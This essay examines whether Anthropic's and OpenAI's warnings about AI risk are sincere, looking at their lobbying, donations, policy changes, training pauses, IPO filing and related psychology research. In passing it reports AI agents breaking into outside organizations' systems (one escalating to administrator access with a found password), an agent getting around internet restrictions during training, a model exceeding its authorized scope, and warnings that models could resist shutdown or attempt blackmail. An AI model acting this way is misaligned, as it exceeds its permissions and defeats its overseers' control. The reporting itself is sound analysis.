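Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied on AI laws, rewritten their safety policies and stopped some of their own training, and people at both companies have put money into elections. These acts can be better evidence than interviews because some of them cost money. But an act is informative only if a company that believes its warnings would behave differently from one that merely profits from them. A company that thought AI might kill everyone should want laws that could block its own models, and should sometimes give up revenue before anything has gone wrong. A company that merely profits from its warnings would praise regulation in general but oppose specific bills, and would give up revenue only after an accident or a lawsuit all but forced it to.

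### Lobbying on AI laws

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged European Union officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" under the AI Act, a label that carries strict requirements for documentation and human oversight. Altman had signed the statement on extinction three weeks before the report. The positions are compatible, since the lobbying came before the statement and nobody thought GPT-3 could cause human extinction. But a company that feared GPT-3's successors had good reason to ask for a rule that would cover them.

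California's SB 1047 was a harder test in 2024. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it and argued that regulation should come from Congress, fifteen months after Altman had asked senators to create a licensing agency. Many people honestly prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but Congress was nowhere near passing one, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rules in the meantime. Musk backed the bill even though it would have covered xAI.

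Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Newsom vetoed it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum that sets out critics' case against Anthropic, accuses the company of resisting independent agencies, whistleblower protections and "pre-harm enforcement" while keeping up an image of supporting oversight. Pre-harm enforcement lets a state act against a careless company before anyone gets hurt. For most products, the threat of paying damages may be enough to make a company careful. It is strange that Anthropic resisted this power, because nobody could sue after an extinction.

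Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the company's reasons. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day threaten humanity but not what form the danger would take, and it feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. It therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass three of them: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. The critics on the forum accuse Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of falsely claiming that RAISE would harm small companies, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account. The laws also required little new work from Anthropic, which was already publishing a safety policy and test results, so an opportunist could have supported them too.

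Amodei asks for much more in the same essay. He wants outside testers to check every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release before the model caused harm, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The threshold would apply to the largest developers first, which counts against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

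Someone who sincerely believed the warnings and had seen stronger evidence for them would make such a proposal, and Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview changed his view of what was needed. But an opportunist who expected the proposal to fail could also make it with little risk. ABC News reported in September that President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence of whether it is sincere once a bill of this kind has the votes to pass.

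### Money in elections

People at the two companies have funded opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against strict state AI laws and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but the donation is hard to reconcile with his company's calls for regulation. Someone who expected superintelligence to be dangerous might still oppose a badly written state law, but would have less reason to campaign against a legislator whose law only required safety plans and incident reports.

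In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A company that sincerely believed its warnings would do this, since the candidates it helps might restrict Anthropic. Critics who suspect regulatory capture can point out that these candidates might restrict its rivals more. The donation was also small for a company that took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million in a little over five hours.

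### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required the company to pause training more dangerous models if stronger safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic made this change voluntarily, and it spared the company a sacrifice it might later have had to make. One would expect the same from an opportunist who had enjoyed the credit for a promise and saw that he would soon have to keep it. Someone who sincerely believed the warnings might also drop the pledge if he had come to think that pausing alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, but he would then owe the public an explanation of what would make him stop instead. Anthropic promised regular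 risk reports and a published plan for safety work, which give outsiders more information but do not stop a training run.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause was weaker than many people remember. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post on the policy's history, points out that the pause was only "implicit" in the first version, which also reserved Anthropic's right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Yet employees told one longtime critic, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy "binds them to a mast". A promise that a company may rewrite when keeping it becomes difficult is weak evidence of commitment, and the employees who repeated this claim had either not read the clause or not taken it seriously.

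February's revision was also not the first. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, which grades developers on risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The forum's critics say Anthropic also removed commitments to plan for pauses and to define the next level of danger before training models at the current one, without openly acknowledging it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that each loosening came at a higher valuation. That proves little, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any series of dates would show the same pattern. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, because if Anthropic had been learning from experience alone, it would probably have tightened some of these commitments as its models became more dangerous.

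### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved release

Both companies held back some work in the summer and autumn of 2026, though no law required them to. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in August, and Anthropic described its own in a post on August 31. OpenAI's second pause came in late September. The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had begun releasing on September 3.

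| Step | What prompted it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a score | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Two weeks' delay to that training, and a longer one to its largest planned run |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks and its outside hacking tests | Its models had broken into real organizations during such tests | Several weeks' delay to part of its work |
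| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions during training | Open-ended, until it has more safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The sales from an October release |

The first three steps followed incidents, so they are weak evidence of what the companies believe about extinction. Any firm whose software had broken into another company's systems would stop and investigate, if only on its lawyers' advice. The pauses do count against the strongest form of the marketing theory, which holds that the companies invented the danger to attract investors, because a company has no need to stop training over a danger it made up. How the pauses end will be better evidence. A sincere company would name a test that must be passed before training resumes and let an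 outsider confirm the result, while an opportunistic one would resume quietly once attention had moved on.

OpenAI has also used its September pause to its advantage. The company mentioned it to the Associated Press, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri cited it after Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The pause's benefit to OpenAI in court and in the press partly offsets the lost training time.

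The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and it had harmed no one outside the company. OpenAI gave up sales just as it was preparing to offer shares to the public. But it also had a commercial reason to hold the release back, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The delay may also be short, since by late October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a version 6.2.

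### Outside evaluators

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from independent organizations who work inside the company and examine its models as it develops them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei made his commitment days after Coxon's resignation and two months after the first reports of break-ins, so public pressure surely contributed, but he was not responding to a regulator's demand or a particular accident.

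How much a company risks by hosting outside evaluators depends on terms the company controls. If Anthropic chooses the evaluators, pays them and approves what they publish, it risks little, and an opportunistic company would gladly host them on those terms. If they can publish bad news without permission, they could embarrass the company before a major launch, and outsiders could learn something from their silence. A company that meant its warnings would want evaluators to have that freedom. It might also let them delay a release, a power close to one Amodei has proposed for governments.

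Anthropic took on only one part of Amodei's September plan by itself, the part about evaluators. It made the rest, including slower development, conditional on other companies joining in.

### Altman's changes of tone

Altman has spoken about the danger since before OpenAI was founded, and his emphasis has changed several times. The table lists his statements alongside OpenAI's situation at each date.

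| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Not yet founded; it would soon need donors and researchers |
| 2016 | He prepares for survival, with an attack by AI among the possible disasters | A nonprofit with nothing to sell |
| First half of 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us"; Congress should license powerful models | Microsoft had just agreed to invest billions, and lawmakers were starting to consider rules |
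| November 2023 to September 2024 | He doesn't expect everyone to go extinct; his essay on the coming age names only job disruption as a specific drawback | Opposing SB 1047 and about to raise $6.6 billion |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" | Raising money for very large data centers |
| September 2026 | Development should be slower than it could be | Preparing a share sale after its agents' break-ins |

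Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against the AI companies, quotes a 2016 New Yorker profile in which Altman talks about preparing for disaster. The complaint makes it sound as though he was preparing mainly for AI, but in the profile he also mentions an engineered virus and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

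Altman's tone grew more optimistic between 2023 and 2025. If it had followed the evidence, it should have darkened as the models improved, unless he had seen progress on controlling them. OpenAI's needs explain most of the changes in his tone better. Fear of AI gave idealistic researchers a good reason to join a nonprofit in 2015. Asking for licensing in 2023 made Altman look responsible to senators who knew little about him. By 2025 he no longer wanted licensing, which would have slowed a company that was spending heavily to stay ahead.

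This kind of matching is easy to overdo, because OpenAI has needed money and goodwill at every date in the table and a critic can link almost any statement to one of those needs. Even so, the match is poor in 2024, when Altman was raising billions but warned less, as Lovely noticed.

Altman's belief may not have changed, since he reaffirmed his 2015 view in October 2025. If it hasn't, he was sincere throughout, but he volunteered the belief when doing so was useful and otherwise waited until someone asked. That is a failure of candor, and it mattered most in 2024 and 2025, when legislators were deciding whether to regulate his company.

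### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, six weeks after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the filing. Anthropic adds that it can't assure investors it will achieve this purpose.

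Its sentences about extinction are cautious. In one that Boston 25 News quotes, the risks arise particularly if advanced systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy. In another, they arise if such systems are "not developed and deployed responsibly". Zvi complained about this passive voice, which let the lawyers leave out who would misuse the systems, allow them to operate or develop them irresponsibly. The lawyers also left out how likely any of this is, at least in the passages that reporters picked out as the most alarming. Amodei, by contrast, has publicly given a figure of 25%, and Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans.

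Zvi charges that Anthropic plays the danger down, partly because of its grammar. He also says the company treats alignment mostly as a "prosaic" matter, meaning ordinary engineering trouble that a competent firm can manage, and points out that it tells investors it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An investor could conclude that extinction is just another remote risk, like lawsuits or the loss of key staff.

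Anthropic is much more specific about things that have already happened. Mills reported its disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. In a passage Nolan quotes, it also warned that its models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model "could undermine that work". According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that AI models could resist shutdown and try blackmail to stay in operation.

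Mills called the result "unusually candid". She and Zvi can both be right, because she was comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings and he was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. The law may also explain the uneven detail. Shareholders could sue Anthropic for hiding a break-in, but if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue it for understating that risk. A prospectus also focuses on what might harm an investment, and Anthropic repeatedly warns that a disaster, including one caused by a rival's model, could "adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus written for the public.

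The prospectus's treatment of extinction doesn't show whether Anthropic is honest or opportunistic. An honest company with cautious lawyers would have written roughly the same document as an opportunistic company that thought fear helped with voters but put off shareholders.

Anthropic's finances bear more directly on whether it could stop. Zvi calculates that it held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a long pause in training. But it has also signed cloud contracts worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $67 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could pay as long as customers kept using its existing models, but would struggle to if they left for a rival's newer ones. A company that seriously expected to have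 to stop would have wanted a way out of those contracts, though computing power is so scarce that suppliers may have refused to offer one.

### Penalties and the weeks after the filing

Anthropic's heaviest penalty over its principles came from limiting how the government could use its models, not from warning about extinction. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labeled it a security risk. Nolan explains that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court found in August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. In September an appeals panel upheld the security-risk label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

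Anthropic's dispute with its customer, the US government, is still the best evidence in the record that the company will lose money for a principle. No accident forced it to take a stand, and it did not give in when it was penalized. An opportunist would have found acceptable wording and kept the contracts. But the dispute was about what people may do with today's models, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's character than of how likely its leaders think extinction is.

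Until recently, the penalties companies faced for their warnings had been mostly verbal. Sacks, for example, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The warnings don't seem to have hurt sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards, but Zvi attributes the slower growth to weaker models, customers' concerns about data retention and a strong competitor. Anthropic's share price also held up, closing 17% above the $83 offer price on the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

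On November 12 four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs accept the executives' warnings. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, and they quote Amodei's 25% figure, Altman's remarks from 2015 and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also quote a passage on uninsurable disasters from an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed two days earlier. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of the groups, as saying, "For years, the executives building these systems have warned us".

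If the court granted the order, the warnings would have helped shut down the companies' main business. Staying quiet would not have fully protected them, since the plaintiffs also sued Meta, whose chief executive they could quote only on "safety concerns" and the need to keep control of superintelligence. Still, any company lawyer who reads the complaint will want executives to say less, so warnings made after November 12 are a little more persuasive than earlier ones.

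On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its CEO, Dario Amodei, again named loss of control over powerful systems among the dangers. He also promised that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported.

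Amodei attached no condition about rivals to the promise, so it goes further than what Zvi found in the prospectus and the policy Anthropic adopted in February. It also came a day after the company had set the price of its shares, so the investors who supplied the $81.3 billion had committed their money before they heard it. Because he and his co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, shareholders can't easily make him break the promise, and they can't hold him to it either. He named no test that a model must pass and no outsider who would judge whether Anthropic's confidence was justified.

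## How people respond to a warning that comes from the seller

If warnings help AI companies in the ways critics claim, they must change people's behavior or attitudes, such as what they buy, which laws they support or how much they care about present harms. Psychologists have tested similar reactions using cigarettes, sweeteners and jars of coins, and a few researchers have tested how people respond to stories about AI. Evidence of such a reaction would show that warnings can help the companies, but not that anyone there planned it.

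### Advertisements that admit a flaw

Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times that fear has "worked brilliantly" as a sales pitch for AI. She points to research going back to the 1940s in which arguments became more persuasive when speakers acknowledged their weaknesses, especially to educated or skeptical listeners. Researchers call such messages two-sided, and Martin Eisend pooled experiments on them in a 2006 meta-analysis, *Two-sided advertising*. Later researchers cite it, among other work, for the idea that people who hear a product's pros and cons feel better informed and more confident about it.

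*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) tested whether a warning can increase sales. In one study, 71 Israeli smokers saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, and half of them saw a version with a warning about smoking. They could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. In a second study, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener, with or without a warning, and could buy some either at once or two weeks later. In another, 76 men, half of whom had seen a warning about weight gain, rated a hair-loss drug on a seven-point scale, either at once or after two weeks.

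| Product and measure | No delay, no warning | No delay, warning | Delay, no warning | Delay, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss drug, rating out of 7 | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

The warning put people off when there was no delay but made the product more attractive when there was one. The interaction between warning and delay accounted for 12% of the variation in cigarette orders and 13% in sweetener orders.

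Steinhart and colleagues explain that people think about near events in concrete detail, including side effects, and about distant ones in broader terms, such as whether they trust the message. Two weeks after seeing the hair-loss advertisement, men who had seen it with the warning rated the ad's trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 for men who had seen it without. Men who rated the ad right after seeing it trusted both versions about equally.

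The samples were small. The cigarette result for delayed delivery depends on 34 people, and their orders varied so much that a few heavy buyers may have produced most of the difference.

The result also surprised experts. Twenty-three marketing professors looked at the cigarette advertisement and, on average, thought people's opinion of the product was more likely to worsen over time than to improve. If they couldn't foresee the effect, Amodei could benefit from it without having planned to. Critics who say he planned it need other evidence, such as internal messages about how to use the warnings.

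### How far side-effect warnings resemble extinction warnings

Some of this may carry over to AI. Executives mostly warn about models that don't exist yet, and months may pass before a listener buys a subscription or a share. By then, the listener may have forgotten the details of the warning and remember only that Anthropic seemed honest.

But the explanation depends on the side effects being secondary, because distance makes people neglect secondary details. In pilot studies, participants rated the trustworthiness of each advertisement as more central to their judgment of the product than the side effects were. Extinction is hardly secondary, so listeners who take it as Amodei's main point should still have it in mind months later.

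Another difference is that a smoker can avoid much of the risk by not buying cigarettes, while someone who cancels a Claude subscription is about as likely to die in an AI catastrophe as before. A warning therefore gives customers little reason to buy less, even right after hearing it. It gives them more reason to support a law that restricts every company, but Steinhart and colleagues didn't study how people vote.

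Participants probably also assumed the law required the warnings. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test voluntary warnings, but most people in their pilot studies didn't believe a seller had volunteered one. Amodei volunteered his estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. Listeners who know this may trust him more, or they may suspect a hidden motive, as many of his critics do.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

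An executive who says AI is dangerous is telling people something about his product. He discloses a conflict of interest only if he also says what he stands to gain, as Mary Phuong did when she mentioned her pay.

Disclosure of this kind can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of six jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimates were too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some estimators, in large bold type under the advice, and hid it from others.

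Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the results for all 147 participants. The jars held an average of $18.16. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested $16.48 on average, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, too little to offset the extra $4.00 in the advisers' suggestions. The average error was $6.69 when the conflict was disclosed and $5.14 when it was hidden.

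Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning.

The jars were hard to judge, and most people guessed too low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second study in the dissertation, with 261 people, used four real houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $236,000 when their conflict was hidden and about $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

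How these results apply to an AI executive depends on how alarm affects investors. Admitting that he owns shares might lead him to exaggerate the danger more if alarm attracts investors, or to understate it if alarm frightens them away. The experiments can't settle which effect alarm has.

Researchers also disagree about whether disclosure helps audiences. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, who studied advisers with reputations to protect in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a reputation for accuracy depends on clients finding out who was right. If an executive gives a 10% chance of extinction and everyone survives, nobody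 will know whether the figure was too high.

People also find it hard to ignore a number they distrust. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers moved toward the suggestion, and telling them that it came from someone trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference. Amodei's 25% may likewise influence people who think he chose it to impress investors.

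### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

Swoboda and colleagues doubted that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but they ran no experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short summaries, which ChatGPT had adapted from real news stories. Depending on their group, they read about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

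The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18 points, so alarm about one danger may have spread to the other.

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and they didn't find it again in the third and largest study. People in that study also thought AI much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

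These experiments count against the claim that frightening headlines make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. They don't show whether the warnings take up lawmakers' time, which would matter more to a company trying to avoid regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

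Extinction may also be a poor topic for a company that wants voters to demand new laws. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This fits Marcus's suspicion better than Sacks's, since a company that wanted to look responsible without provoking new laws could talk about extinction fairly safely.

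### Opinion polls around the September warnings

Many Americans feared extinction from AI before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, days after Coxon's post, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The two polls used different questions, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the warnings.

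Quinnipiac University asked a more comparable question before and after. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents in September, a three-point rise could easily be chance. The warnings don't seem to have changed people's general opinion of AI much.

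People can distrust AI executives and still share their fears. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but 74% had little or no trust in executives at AI companies (Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that the companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73% still worried that the companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. If the calls for caution were meant to improve the companies' image, they had not won over most of the public by then, though these polls can't rule out that trust would have been even lower without them.

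Support for regulation was much stronger than trust in the companies:

- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.
- In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards.
- About eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

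Most people, however, did not want the companies in charge. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a poll in which people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 adults in August who should oversee AI, and only 18% chose an industry coalition, though 29% of daily AI users did.

These answers would discourage a company that hoped to frighten voters into letting it supervise itself. They are less of an obstacle to regulatory capture, because few voters will check a bill on safety standards for the kind of exemption Yandle described.

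### Sales and share prices

Olson thinks fear has sold AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues almost the opposite, that the public believed the executives and turned against them. Americans have been using AI more while liking it less. In a March Quinnipiac poll, reported in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, more than half said they used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, and 55% expected it to do more harm than good, up from 44%.

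The rises in AI use and pessimism don't show whether warnings attracted customers or drove them away, because both could have other causes. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, which is reason enough to keep using them. Many Americans expect AI to take jobs, which could explain their pessimism.

A better test would be to compare a company's share return on the day of a warning with the returns of similar companies whose leaders had said nothing. But nobody can run this test on Anthropic's September warnings, because its shares weren't trading yet. Its strong third-quarter sales aren't much help either, since the quarter ended only three weeks after Coxon's post.

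No published experiment appears to have tested whether people respond differently to the same AI warning depending on who gives it. Researchers could attribute one warning to an Anthropic executive, a professor or a former employee, then ask people how much they trust it, which laws they support and what they would pay for the company's product. Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said but not who gave the warning.

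*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a speaker with no AI to sell. After a Harvard event on Soares and Yudkowsky's book, 89 audience members gave a median estimate of 70% for the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. But they had chosen to attend, and no AI executive gave the same talk to a similar audience. If people in a proper comparison offered to pay more for AI after hearing an executive than after hearing a professor, critics would have direct evidence that a seller's warning can work as an advertisement.

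## The claim that someone else would build it anyway

Coxon asked why executives who expect a catastrophe keep building. Their usual answer is that advanced AI is coming whatever any one company does. In the January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* excerpted, Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that people are "about to be handed" enormous power, but did not say who will hand it to them. In another passage, which Lockwood quotes on his website, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. OpenAI's leaders argued in a May 2023 post that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) took the post to mean that superintelligence was inevitable and that there was no going back.

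Statements like these can make three separate claims:

- Someone will build superintelligence eventually.
- Someone would build it just as soon without this company.
- Nobody could stop it, even if companies and governments acted together.

Only the claim about timing bears directly on whether one company should stop. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't excuse a doctor who kills a patient today. An executive who is sure that people will build superintelligence someday still has to ask whether his company is making it happen sooner. Even if no treaty could stop it, a company might delay it by dropping out.

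In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If he is right about both, Anthropic has used up some of the time he now wants the industry to have.

Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI would carry on and could hire many of Anthropic's staff. But if both closed, the next developer would probably need longer to get as far, so the claim that someone else would build the same AI just as soon is much weaker for the two companies together than for either alone.

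### Glover's bandits

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out that someone just as good would take the job if he refused.

Glover distinguished this argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone for that person to notice. Glover answered that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which adds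 up to one lunch, as before.

Anyone who speeds up AI by an amount too small to notice can claim that someone else would build it anyway. But if a hundred teams each bring dangerous models forward by three days, together they bring them forward by about ten months, and each team is responsible for its three days.

The bean example doesn't refute the scientist's excuse, however. If another bandit were waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, dropping out would not save anyone's lunch. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, and he accepted that the excuse can succeed when a replacement is waiting. But he insisted on counting side effects, such as a refusal's influence on other people. Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, so his resignation may not have slowed its training. But it prompted several colleagues to confirm his account in public.

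The replacement also has to be certain. Suppose closing Anthropic had an 80% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of delaying dangerous models by a year. The average delay would be about two and a half months. An executive who says that someone else would *probably* build it still has to explain why that delay isn't worth having.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI could each be right that the other would build superintelligence and still share responsibility for the harm it causes. The argument applies only if the harm would have been prevented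 if both had held back. If Chinese companies would have built it just as soon, the set has to include them too.

### Williams's chemist

Bernard Williams thought a person could have good reason to refuse a job even if a worse replacement was certain to take it. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he described George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has small children and poor health, and he can't find work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to someone with no scruples who would pursue the research more keenly.

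A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept the job, since his family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. Williams thought it unreasonable to expect him to set that opposition aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation, and said George would lose his integrity by doing so.

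Critics object that George would be keeping his hands clean at the expense of the people the weapons might kill. Williams answered in a later essay that someone who refuses because he is horrified by the weapons is thinking about the weapons, not his own virtue. This rebuts the charge of vanity, but the potential victims would still be better off if George, the slower chemist, took the job.

George resembles Coxon more than Amodei. Coxon came to believe that the work should not go on under present conditions, so staying would have meant acting against his convictions. Amodei thinks people should build AI carefully, so building it would not betray that belief.

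But Amodei can't use the older chemist's argument either. It depends on George working more slowly than the man he displaces, whereas Anthropic competes for the lead. George would also be filling an existing post, while Amodei and his co-founders started a new laboratory and gave OpenAI another competitor to stay ahead of.

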